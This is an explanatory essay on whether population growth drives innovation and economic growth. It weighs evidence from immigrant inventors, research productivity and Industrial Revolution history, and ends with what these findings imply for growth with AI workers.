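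A larger population could increase innovation by supplying more potential inventors, which is the only effect in Kremer's model, and more customers. Because ideas are non-rival, a larger market makes more inventions worth the cost of developing them. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and earns $50 per patient. With the same chemists, the company would lose $500 million if it had 10 million patients and gain $500 million if it had 30 million.

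The difference between market size and the number of inventors matters after the demographic transition. A population that grows richer but not larger still offers companies a bigger market, because customers can spend more. The number of inventors rises only if there are more people, or if more of them have the training and time to invent.

### Do new inventors add to the total or displace others?

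On 7 April 1933, the new Nazi government ordered German state institutions to dismiss their Jewish employees, including university professors. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger traced 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those found work in the United States.

The study compares patenting by American inventors across technology classes, the US patent office's categories of inventions. At least one émigré held a patent in 60 of these classes, and only other German chemists did in another 106. German chemists had led the world in the early twentieth century, so American patenting might have grown in all their fields even without the émigrés, and the comparison allows for this. After 1933, patenting by Americans rose by 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

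The émigrés might still have chosen fields that were about to grow. Moser and colleagues therefore also predicted the émigrés' fields from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. This raised the estimate to 71 percent, perhaps because anti-Semitism in the United States had kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The effect shrank most when the study accounted for each class's earlier trend, so some of the 31 percent may be growth already under way.

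The émigrés' own patents were too few to explain the increase, since only 13 émigrés held US patents, 157 in total. Americans who already worked in these fields did not patent more. The increase came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. This is good evidence that a few people can spread non-rival knowledge widely. We can infer little from it about how much innovation 1 percent more inventors would add, because the émigrés were leading scientists, and the Americans who took up their fields gave up other work to do so.

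In *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2024) measured how much inventors depend on one another. They identified immigrants by comparing a person's year of birth with the year the government issued their Social Security number, since someone who got a number at age 20 or later had probably arrived as an adult. They then linked these people to patents granted between 1990 and 2016. Immigrants were 16 percent of inventors in the United States and produced 23 percent of its patents (Kermani and McQuade 2025, *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*).

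Bernstein and colleagues also studied 9,405 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a similar inventor who had not died, and compared the output of the two inventors' past co-authors. After a death, co-authors' output gradually fell by about 10 percent and stayed lower. The fall was about 16 percent if the dead inventor was an immigrant and 9 percent if the inventor was born in the United States. Co-authors also did worse on projects that had never involved the dead inventor.

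From these losses, Bernstein and colleagues estimated what each group would have produced alone, as a share of all US innovation.

| Group | Actual share | Share without the other group | Share including its effect on the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born inventors | 77% | 60% | 68% |
| Immigrant inventors | 23% | 15% | 32% |

*The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* attributes 32 percent of US innovation to immigrants, counting the 15 percent they produce themselves and the 17 percent that US-born inventors produce because they work with them. An earlier version put the total at 36 percent.

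The calculation probably overstates what the country would lose without immigrants, because a company that cannot hire an immigrant engineer may hire someone else, whose patents would replace some of those lost. Migration is also a poor proxy for population growth, because an inventor who moves from India to the United States does not add to the world's population. Worldwide innovation rises only if the inventor produces more in the new country or makes others more productive there.

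Some of that gain seems to come from mixing people with different knowledge. Immigrant inventors cite foreign patents more often than US-born inventors and are twice as likely to work with colleagues abroad. Kermani and McQuade also describe research on American startups, in which companies that immigrants and US-born people founded together had 28 percent more patents than companies with only US-born founders. This fits the models from the last section, in which contact between groups lets people combine ideas they developed separately, but it means that immigrants may have a larger effect than the same number of additional people who all learned the same things.

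The result in mathematics was the opposite. The Soviet Union cut its mathematicians off from the West for decades, and they specialized in different fields from Western mathematicians. Before 1990 they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. Those who came to the United States published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 6.8 for American mathematicians.

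Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans who had worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with Americans who had not. By one of several measures of overlap, a mathematician whose subjects matched the Soviet pattern exactly published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose subjects were unrelated to it. Over 17 years this adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. Those with the greatest overlap were also more likely to stop publishing. American output fell by roughly as much as the émigrés published, so their arrival hardly raised the total.

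Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to competition for a nearly fixed number of jobs and for the limited attention of other mathematicians. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in the 1990s. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help employ Soviet mathematicians, and all refused.

Some of the evidence against the idea that more researchers produce more innovation is weaker than it looks. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians in Soviet-dominated fields produced fewer "home runs," papers among the most cited of their year. But only a fixed share of papers can rank that high, so if Soviets wrote more of them, others had to write fewer, even if everyone's mathematics improved. Counting papers has a similar problem, because journals have limited space. Patent counts avoid this problem because patent offices don't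 limit how many patents they grant.

The studies also cover different groups of people. Borjas and Doran mainly followed mathematicians who were already working, and Moser and colleagues found no gain for established inventors either. The gains in chemistry came from newcomers, who needed somewhere to work. Borjas and Doran also looked at one group of newcomers, doctoral students. The émigrés' students did better than their classmates, but students of Americans in the same fields did worse, and their losses were larger than the gains of the émigrés' students.

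Results for recent immigrants are also mixed. Moser and colleagues cite one study in which college-educated immigrants raised patenting by other people in the same state, and another that found no significant effect across cities. A reasonable reading is that more capable people produce more ideas when there are jobs and money for them, and mostly displace one another otherwise. In the research equation, L should therefore count only people who can spend time on new ideas. This restriction mattered less for most of history, because farmers and craftsmen improved their methods as they worked.

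### More customers

The best-known test of the customer channel is Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), which used the fact that different age groups need different medicines. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the market for young people's drugs shrank relative to the market for middle-aged people's drugs. Drug companies did not cause this shift, and they could foresee it decades ahead.

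Acemoglu and Linn estimated the potential market for each category of drug from how much each age group spends on it. They held that spending pattern fixed, so the estimates changed only with the size and income of the age groups. When a category's potential market grew by 1 percent, it gained about 4 percent more new drugs, not counting generics.

This is strong evidence that customers affect what companies invent, but weaker evidence that more customers raise the total amount of invention. When the number of middle-aged patients grows, a company can move chemists from acne to heart disease, and the study would find a large response even if the total number of chemists stayed the same. An effect of 4 percent more new products for each 1 percent of extra spending cannot hold for the whole economy, because a country with twice the spending would then produce 16 times as many new products.

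*Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters, 2022) studies a change in total population. After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe came to West Germany, increasing its population by nearly a fifth. The authorities sent them mainly to rural counties, where bombing had destroyed less housing, rather than to places expected to prosper.

Counties that received more expellees remained more populous, gained more manufacturing jobs and eventually had higher incomes per person. Crowding alone would have lowered incomes. Peters fitted a model in which companies develop more products where there are more workers and customers, and estimated that the arrivals had raised West German income per person by about 12 percent after 25 years.

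Much of this gain may have come from farm regions adopting industry that already existed elsewhere, which would not add to the world's stock of ideas. The expellees were both customers and workers, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two roles. But it shows that a large and sudden increase in population need not make people poorer for long, at least in an industrial economy where land accounts for little of output.

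### Many more researchers, but no faster growth

In Kremer's simple model, technology grows twice as fast when there are twice as many inventors. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. If the model were right, productivity should have grown about five times as fast, but its growth did not speed up at all.

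The extra researchers may still have kept growth from slowing. If each discovery makes the next one harder, a country needs more and more researchers just to keep technology growing at the same rate. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, makes the same point about inventions. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not raise the growth of American incomes above its long-run rate of 2 percent a year. One possible explanation is that growth would have slowed without them.

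Another possible explanation for the figures is that the extra researchers spread out over a growing number of products. In the late 1990s, several economists built models in which twice as many people develop twice as many products. Each product then has the same number of researchers as before and improves at the same rate, so total research can rise fivefold while growth stays constant, even if ideas have not become harder to find.

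Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by following research on particular products. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. If the spread of researchers across more products were the whole explanation, research productivity for each product should have stayed constant.

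Computer chips were their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields, in medical research and within individual companies. They found it declining "in virtually every place we look," as quoted in *Investment and the conditions for exponential growth* (2020).

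In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while technology grew somewhat more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year.

Research productivity in a field can fall rapidly each year without progress having become much harder relative to how far the field has advanced. Bloom and colleagues also divided the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which technology improved over the same period. If λ is 1, this ratio gives 1 − φ.

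| | Chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in research productivity per year | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Fall for each 1 percent improvement in technology (1 − φ) | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Fall for each doubling of technology | 13% | 88% |
| Returns to research, 1 ÷ (1 − φ) | about 5 | about 0.32 |

Chip research needed 18 times as many people mainly because the number of transistors had doubled about twenty times, with each doubling only slightly harder than the last. Technology in the economy as a whole has improved far more slowly, and doubling its level would cut each researcher's contribution to its growth rate to about an eighth of what it was. A lasting 1 percent rise in research effort would therefore eventually raise the level of technology by only about a third of a percent.

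### What economists have argued since

*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that people outside academic economics have often misunderstood the 2020 paper. Growth can continue as ideas become harder to find if research effort keeps rising. With returns to research of 0.32, effort that grows by 4 percent a year can sustain technological growth of about 1.3 percent a year. If effort grew only as fast as a population growing by 0.5 percent a year, technology would eventually grow by 0.16 percent a year.

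The idea that research spreads over more products also still has support. The essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* cites a 2025 objection by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that entrepreneurs may turn to new products when existing ones become too difficult to improve. An economy could then always have many young products that are easy to improve, even though research on any long-lived product becomes steadily less productive. Bloom and colleagues mostly studied things with long histories, such as chips and crops, so the decline they found may reflect the aging of those products and not of the whole economy.

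The essay takes a middle position, attributing most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity to the growing difficulty of improving advanced technology. This is sensible, since the economy uses more products than it did in 1930, but it would be surprising if research became harder in every field but not on average.

This disagreement matters for the ideas feedback loop because, if products multiply exactly as fast as people, a larger population does not make existing products improve any faster. Suppose each product improves by 0.1 percent a year and γ is one-third. Under the Malthusian assumption, population then grows by 0.3 percent a year, whether there are 10 million people or a billion. A wider choice of products might itself help feed more people, but growth would still be exponential unless that benefit outweighed the crowding of land. Models of this kind can explain the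 steady growth of the twentieth century, but the several-hundredfold rise in the growth rate before it would need another cause.

### What the estimate means for the acceleration condition

We can use the figure of 0.32 to check whether the loop speeds up growth. The acceleration condition derived earlier was λ − γ(1 − φ) > 0. When φ is below 1, this holds exactly when the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), exceed the fixed-input share, γ. With returns of 0.32, doubling the population eventually makes technology 2^0.32, or about 1.25, times as good. But if γ is one-third, technology has to be 1.26 times as good to support twice as many people at the same income. The extra ideas almost exactly offset the extra crowding, so growth neither speeds up nor slows down much.

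The exponent B and the population doubling times are as follows, assuming that λ is 1, 1 − φ is 3.1, and the first doubling takes 100 years.

| Fixed-input share γ | B | First four doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 100, 62, 38, 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 100, 77, 59, 45 |
| one-third | −0.03 | 100, 102, 105, 107 |
| 0.54 | −0.67 | 100, 160, 255, 406 |

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. With the newer estimate and Kremer's own land share of one-third, the model is almost exactly on the boundary between accelerating and non-accelerating growth. With a land share of one-tenth, Kremer's example for an economy that also uses capital, growth clearly speeds up. With a share of 0.54, which Bouscasse and colleagues preferred for England before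 1760, growth slows down.

Kremer's values of 6/5 for λ and 2/5 for φ imply returns to research of 2, six times the modern estimate. The estimates differ mainly because they measure research effort differently. Kremer counted the whole population, which he assumed to grow by 1 percent a year, while Bloom and colleagues counted spending on formal research, which grew by about 4 percent. Dividing slightly slower technological growth than Kremer assumed by much faster growth in effort gives much lower returns.

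Neither count measures past research effort well. Counting everybody attributes to population growth some gains that came from longer schooling and a larger share of people doing research, so it overstates the returns. Counting only formal research misses the mechanics and farmers who made improvements before companies had laboratories. If some of the growth in formal research replaced their work, total effort grew more slowly than formal research did, and the returns are higher than 0.32. The US figures also leave out ideas from abroad, where research may have grown faster or slower than in the United States.

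The historical growth rates imply returns between these two figures. If γ is one-third and λ is 1, Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B requires returns to research of about 0.74. With the English value of γ, it requires about 1.2. If the ideas feedback loop caused the long acceleration, additional inventors in the past must have produced considerably more new technology than the modern figure suggests. Garfinkel's objection does not rule this out, but it means we cannot assume that a loop between people and ideas must speed growth up. If returns were as low in the past as they seem to be now, and land mattered as much as the English evidence suggests, the acceleration needs a different explanation, such as a change in institutions or in how people went about inventing.

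## Was the Industrial Revolution a matter of population size, or of institutions and culture?

China's population grew from about 100 million in 1685 to 300 million in 1790, when it was roughly a third of the world's. England had about 7 million people at the time, less than 1 percent of the world total. If people everywhere were equally inventive and ideas did not cross borders, China would have produced about forty times as many new ideas as England. Yet sustained growth in income per person began in England. Broadberry (2007), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Very Long Run Growth*, finds the technological stagnation of China and Mughal India hard to understand if a growing population sets off an industrial revolution.

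### What a theory of size can claim

Because ideas cross borders, a model based on population size can predict roughly when the world should start to grow quickly, but not where. Kremer accepts that inventiveness per person, δ in the research equation, depends on economic and political institutions. He thinks differences in institutions may explain most of the variation in research between countries, or over short periods. His model requires only that inventiveness does not depend on population over the long run.

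The Industrial Revolution took about a century, which is short compared with the million years that Kremer studied. He could therefore be right about the long acceleration even if something other than population size explains the revolution.

The date of the take-off also depends on how inventive each person is (δ). In Kremer's simple model, a world of 425 million people, as in 1500, would reach infinite population after about 450 years, or 900 years if each person were half as inventive. A theory that leaves δ unexplained therefore can't date the take-off to within several centuries.

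Broadberry sees this question as dividing theorists from historians. Theorists tend to model the whole world and treat an industrial revolution as inevitable, whereas historians compare countries and leave more room for chance. Most of the historians' explanations are about why people in Britain had more reason to invent or were better at it.

### Secure property and limited government

People invest less if they expect the government to take the proceeds. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) argues that a ruler's promise to respect property is worth little unless something stops the ruler from breaking it, especially in wartime, when the ruler needs money now more than a good reputation later. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 for a year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until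 1628.

The Glorious Revolution of 1688 made it much harder for the Crown to break its promises. Parliament, which represented the wealthy, now had to agree to any change in the terms of a loan, and it set aside particular taxes to pay the interest. Judges became independent of the Crown. The Bank of England, founded in 1694 to manage a large government loan, could not lend the Crown money without Parliament's consent.

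Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, an increase from 2–3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. Private finance grew too, with trade in one class of securities rising from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million a year two decades later.

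This is good evidence that lenders trusted the new government, but it has little bearing on invention. North and Weingast admit that data on general economic activity are too sparse for a major test of their thesis. According to *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, the economic historian Greg Clark found that interest rates showed no break after 1688, which suggests that property was already secure. Clark also doubted that the events of 1688 explained an industrial revolution that began around 1760. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) defends the view that 1688 was a turning point, but a political turning point would not explain why industrialization began some seventy years later.

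The Netherlands is also a problem for the institutional explanation. The Dutch had overthrown absolute rule a century before the English, and they led Europe's economy in the seventeenth century. Holland could borrow £5 million for the long term at 4 percent when the English Crown was paying between 6 and 30 percent on small short-term loans. Yet the Industrial Revolution did not start in the Netherlands, so limited government was not enough to cause it, though it may have been necessary.

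If English productivity began to grow around 1600, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, the cause must be older than 1688. They suggest looking at the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the spread of literacy, and the growth of international trade. In 2005, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson offered an institutional account that starts before 1688. They argued that Atlantic trade after 1500 enriched merchants, who then won limits on royal power in countries where kings were not already too strong. Their evidence includes the growth of Western European cities from about 1500, well before the political changes in England.

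Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, notes that Parliament has medieval origins and that similar bodies developed elsewhere in Europe. But by the eighteenth century, England was the only European country with both a capable state and strong limits on its rulers. This long history makes the institutional account more plausible as a slow process but harder to test, because there is no longer a single date at which growth should have changed.

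The history of patents also suggests slow change, because England's patent law rewarded invention much more once people had learned to use it. The law dates from 1624, and its formal rules did not change until 1835. Few seventeenth-century inventors used it, and most preferred to keep their methods secret. By the mid-eighteenth century, according to research by Christine MacLeod that Broadberry cites, inventors took a serious risk if they did not patent their inventions.

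### A culture of useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, places more weight on what people knew and how they regarded new ideas. He distinguishes between knowing how to do something and knowing why it works, as Econlib explains. A farmer may know that manure improves a field, but a chemist who knows that manure supplies nitrogen can look for nitrogen elsewhere. Trial and error tends to run into dead ends when people don't know why something works.

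Many societies before Britain made inventions and even had some growth, but their growth did not last. According to the American public radio station WFAE (2025), Mokyr argues that Britain succeeded because it embraced science, technology and disruptive change, partly under the influence of the Enlightenment. This explanation fits the timing better than the Glorious Revolution does, since the Scientific Revolution took place in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

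In the research equation, knowing why things work would raise φ, because each discovery would make further discoveries easier. With λ at 1, a rise in φ from 0 to one-half would double the returns to research. This change in how technology builds on itself would be lasting, and it could happen without any change in population.

The main objection is that many early inventions owed little to science. James Hargreaves, a tinkerer who made small mechanical improvements, invented the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin several threads at once. Science therefore better explains why growth continued through the nineteenth century than why it began. A society's openness to new ideas is also hard to measure except by counting its inventions, which would make the explanation circular. Scientists across Europe read one another's work, so the theory still has to explain why British workshops used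 that work more than French ones.

### Expensive labor and cheap coal

Robert Allen's explanation does not depend on cultural differences. He argues that British wages were unusually high compared with the cost of coal and machinery, which made it worth developing machines to replace workers. Suppose a machine does the work of three spinners and costs £10 a year to run. It saves its owner £5 a year where each spinner earns £5, but loses £4 where each earns £2. Nobody in the low-wage country would pay to develop it, however inventive people there were. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. Later improvements cut running costs enough to make machines profitable in low-wage countries too, which would explain why industry spread.

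Critics dispute the wage figures. Jane Humphries objected that most spinners were women and children and that many earned very little, whereas the evidence for high British wages comes largely from men in the building trades. If the labor that the jenny replaced was cheap, high wages cannot explain why someone invented it.

This account also reverses the role of population in Kremer's model. More people on the same land means lower wages, and so less reason to invent machines that save labor. Crowding would then make a country like China invent less. Kremer replied to a similar argument that population usually grew in response to better technology, so wages did not fall over the long run. But that reply does not apply to a century in which a population tripled without much new technology.

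### Coal and colonies

Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. England escaped because it had coal, which replaced firewood, and because American plantations supplied goods such as cotton that would otherwise have taken up fields at home. He called the land England effectively gained this way "ghost acres."

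In the production function, ghost acres increase T, the supply of land. With γ at one-third, doubling the land lets a country feed twice as many people at the same income, or raises the income of the same number of people by 26 percent. But the gain happens only once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) puts growth in Britain and Sweden at about 1.5 percent a year over the past two centuries, which multiplies income by almost 20. A country would need more than 7,000 times as much land to get the same increase from land alone.

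Extra land may still have mattered because of its timing. Galor and Weil (2000) suggest in *Population, Technology, and Growth* that imported grain and emigration relieved Europe's land shortage in the nineteenth century, when incomes had begun to rise but births had not yet fallen. Without that relief, population growth might have used up the gains. Tepper and Borowiecki (2015) estimated how fast the British population could grow without lowering living standards. By their estimate, this limit rose from a very low level in the late seventeenth century to more than any population has ever needed by the early nineteenth. They attribute most of the rise to better technology and the move out of farming, and little of it to coal, capital or trade.

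Coal probably mattered more than that suggests, because steam power made much of the move out of farming possible. Broadberry also argues that steam had so many uses, and so much room for improvement, that growth did not fade as it had after earlier bursts of invention. But this makes coal important as part of a technology that someone still had to develop.

### Tests that set size against the other explanations

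The most direct test of whether population size mattered is a 2009 paper by Crafts and Mills, which found no sign that a larger English population improved technology. Their test would probably have missed a modest effect. England's population rose by 36 percent between 1660 and 1780. In Kremer's simple model, if England had relied on its own inventors, that increase would have raised the growth rate of technology by 36 percent, for example from 2 to 2.7 percent a decade. Estimates of early English productivity growth are uncertain by more than that difference.

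A stronger argument against size is the abruptness of the change. By Crafts and Mills's later estimate, the population growth that England could absorb at constant wages rose nearly fourfold around 1760. World population grew by only about two-thirds between 1650 and 1800, so size alone would not explain the jump even if every idea in the world had reached England at once. Part of the jump may come from the declining importance of land. The population growth that an economy can absorb is the growth rate of technology divided by γ, so a fall in γ from 0.54 to one-third would by itself raise absorbable growth by about 60 percent. Size and land together would raise it around 2.7 times, which still leaves part of the rise unexplained.

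Crafts and Mills also simulated what would have happened if the same population boom had come before the Industrial Revolution, and found that wages would have collapsed. Rapid population growth therefore did not guarantee better technology within a few decades, and England could support it only because technology was already improving for other reasons.

Jones's 2001 model can be used to compare the two causes because it includes both the feedback between population and ideas and the share of output that goes to inventors. When Jones kept that share lower, the Industrial Revolution arrived more than 300 years later. He concluded that better rewards for inventors were the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth. In this model, population size makes an eventual take-off likely, but institutions largely determine which century it happens in.

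Broadberry takes the result to show that no industrial revolution would have occurred without the change in rewards, which seems too strong. With φ at one-half, as Jones assumed, and γ at one-third, the acceleration condition holds whenever λ is above one-sixth, so growth in the model should speed up eventually even if rewards stay low. Broadberry more fairly criticizes Jones for changing the inventors' share from outside the model without explaining why it rose. The 300 years therefore measure how much such a change would matter, but are not evidence that it happened.

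### How size and institutions can work together

Galor and Weil proposed how slow population growth could produce a sudden change. They start from an argument by the economist Theodore Schultz. If farming methods never change, children can learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and schooling helps people judge and use new methods. Parents therefore pay for more schooling when technology improves faster, and have fewer children because each one costs more. Better-educated children then improve technology faster still.

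In the theory, schooling depends on the growth rate of technology, which in turn depends on schooling and population. Suppose technology grows by 0.5 percent a year per billion people if no one has schooling, and three times as fast if everyone does. Suppose also that parents pay for schooling only when technology grows by more than 0.5 percent a year.

| Population | Growth of technology without schooling | Growth of technology with schooling | Which state can last |
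|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.1% | 0.3% | Only without schooling |
| 500 million | 0.25% | 0.75% | Either |
| 1.2 billion | 0.6% | 1.8% | Only with schooling |

A world that starts small has no schooling while its population slowly grows. When the population passes one billion, technology improves just fast enough to make schooling worthwhile, and the growth rate of technology then triples. People looking back would see an abrupt break, although population had been growing slowly all along. In Galor and Weil's version, higher incomes at first lead to more children as well as more schooling. Population growth falls only later, when the effect on schooling outweighs the effect on the number of children.

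Institutions and culture could matter most in the middle row. At 500 million people, a society can remain without schooling indefinitely. But if something such as a religion that expects everyone to read persuades parents to educate their children, growth becomes fast enough to keep schooling worthwhile. Galor and Weil note that shocks could have this effect but do not pursue the possibility. This mechanism would explain why a small country might take off first, because local customs would determine which societies made the change early once size had made it possible.

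The evidence on schooling fits the later part of this story better than the beginning. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 5.2 years for those born between 1852 and 1856 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Most of the increase came after the first factories, and long after English productivity began to grow. Broadberry points out, however, that Britain and Holland had been investing in education and limiting births since the late Middle Ages, so schooling may have contributed earlier than these averages suggest.

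Galor and Weil also describe a version of their model in which population size plays no part. If the value of schooling rises with the level of technology rather than with its growth rate, an economy with a constant population would eventually take off too. They reject this version because it requires that new technology favored educated workers throughout history, whereas some industrial machines replaced skilled workers. The two versions would produce similar histories, so the take-off by itself does not show that population caused it.

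Institutions may also depend on size. Joel Mokyr and John Nye discuss an argument by the economist Mancur Olson that the civil wars and the Glorious Revolution made Britain a single large jurisdiction. Guilds could keep a new machine out of one town, but not easily out of a whole country. A patent is also worth more where one law covers more customers. If a patent costs £200 to register and defend, and each workshop that uses the invention pays £1, the patent is profitable only if more than 200 workshops use it. Growing populations could therefore have encouraged better institutions as well as more inventors. But China was also one large jurisdiction, with many more customers, so size cannot have been sufficient either.

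### If the acceleration was a one-off

The answer matters for forecasts because the case for AI restarting the loop relies partly on this history. If for thousands of years growth did not depend on population, and then new institutions made people ten times as inventive, growth would have risen tenfold and settled at its new rate. On this reading of the data, the acceleration was a one-off change, and renewed rapid growth in the number of workers would not by itself repeat it.

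A rise in inventiveness, δ, makes growth faster at every size, but does not change whether growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, because δ does not appear in the acceleration condition, λ − γ(1 − φ) > 0. Evidence that institutions caused the Industrial Revolution therefore removes a reason to believe that the condition held in the past, but does not show that it failed. It also does not settle whether the condition would hold with AI workers, for whom land may matter much less than it did for farmers.

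These accounts differ on how AI workers would affect growth. In Galor and Weil's theory, the move from no schooling to universal schooling can happen only once, but technology still improves faster when there are more people, so additional workers should speed up growth again. If Jones is right about rewards for inventors, additional AI workers would help, but how much they invented would depend on whether anyone could profit from the results. If Allen is right, one of the original reasons for inventing machines was that human labor was expensive. Abundant AI labor might weaken that incentive, and companies would instead have reason to economize on whatever remained expensive, such as computer chips or energy.

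Mokyr argues that growth lasts only as long as a society tolerates the disruption new technology causes. John Hassler, who chaired the committee for the 2025 prize, warned in a press release from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences that growth "cannot be taken for granted" and could give way to stagnation again. More workers, human or artificial, would not remove that risk, because companies and governments could still refuse to use what those workers invented.

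## Why did growth stop speeding up?

Supporters of the ideas feedback loop usually say growth stopped speeding up because people in rich countries stopped turning extra output into extra children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates this change to about 1880. Extra output still paid for tools and research afterwards, but Davidson argues that these alone could not make growth speed up, because each new machine adds less than the last when there are no new workers to run it.

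### Why richer parents had fewer children

In Jones's 2001 model, births eventually fall because children take time, and time becomes more expensive as wages rise. It also matters whose wages rise. Suppose a man can earn £100 a month and his wife £50, and each child takes up a fifth of her working time. A child then costs the couple £10, or about 7 percent of their income. If only his wage doubles, the cost falls to 4 percent and they can more easily afford another child. If only hers doubles, it rises to 10 percent. Oded Galor and David Weil argued in 1996 that industrial machinery lowered birth rates by making physical strength matter less, which raised women's wages relative to men's.

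Births fall in Galor and Weil's later theory because schooling makes each child more expensive. The English figures fit this reasonably well, since birth rates fell in the same half-century that average schooling rose by nearly four years.

Falling child mortality explains less of the slowdown in population growth than one might expect. If one child in three dies young, a couple needs three births on average to raise two adults, while two births are enough if hardly any die. Births fall by a third, but the next generation is the same size. Population growth slows only if parents had also been having extra children as insurance and no longer need to.

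Births have kept falling in countries that have long been rich. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute this more to a change in priorities than to the costs or policies of any particular period. They argue that new norms about work, parenting and leisure make parenthood less central to adult life. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, emphasizes women's greater autonomy. Women often gain more than men from abandoning traditional roles, so when men seem unlikely to change, some women with careers have no children or wait too long to have them. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, argues that modern life also makes it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third.

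None of these explanations suggests that higher output will bring back higher births. If anything, growth in output raises the wages parents give up when they spend time on children. Governments have had little success in raising births either. Romania's births jumped when it banned abortion in 1967, but Goldin finds that such policies rarely led to lasting increases.

### Does the date fit?

American income per person has grown at a steady rate since about 1870, which is consistent with a break around 1880, but world output shows no break then. The table combines DeLong's estimates of income per person with Kremer's population series.

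| Period | Population growth per year | Growth of income per person per year | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

World output grew faster in the first half of the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, despite two world wars. Population growth kept rising until the 1960s, when it reached 2 percent a year.

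Davidson helps to explain the gap by dividing world growth into income growth in the richest countries, catch-up growth in the others, and population growth. Poorer countries could adopt machines and medicines that already existed, so their incomes rose, and their death rates fell long before their birth rates did. World fertility was still about 5 births per woman in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). Catch-up could therefore speed up world growth for decades after growth in the richest countries had levelled off.

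But catch-up does not explain why the extra people had so little effect on the richest countries. Ideas cross borders, so in Kremer's simple model the billions of people born after 1900 should have sped up technology everywhere. They may not have done so because most had little schooling and no access to a laboratory. Jones suggests that the world has missed many talented researchers because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Frontier technology may therefore depend mainly on the population of the countries that produce new ideas.

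In the richest countries, the demographic transition was too gradual to have a single date. French birth rates began to fall about a century before those of northern Europe. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1820 onwards. Births also take 20 years or more to affect the number of inventors. The transition can explain why growth in these countries stopped speeding up between the middle of the nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, but it can't by itself explain why growth then became so steady. Davidson points out that this steadiness is less striking in England and Western Europe than in the United States.

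### The rate at which growth settles

Once births no longer follow output, the number of researchers depends on factors outside the feedback loop. If φ is below 1 and that number grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of technology settles at the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Kremer used this condition to find his values for λ and φ.

In a worked example from *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth (2014)*, research effort grew by 4.2 percent a year and technology by 1.61 percent, so the returns to research were 1.61 ÷ 4.2, or 0.38.

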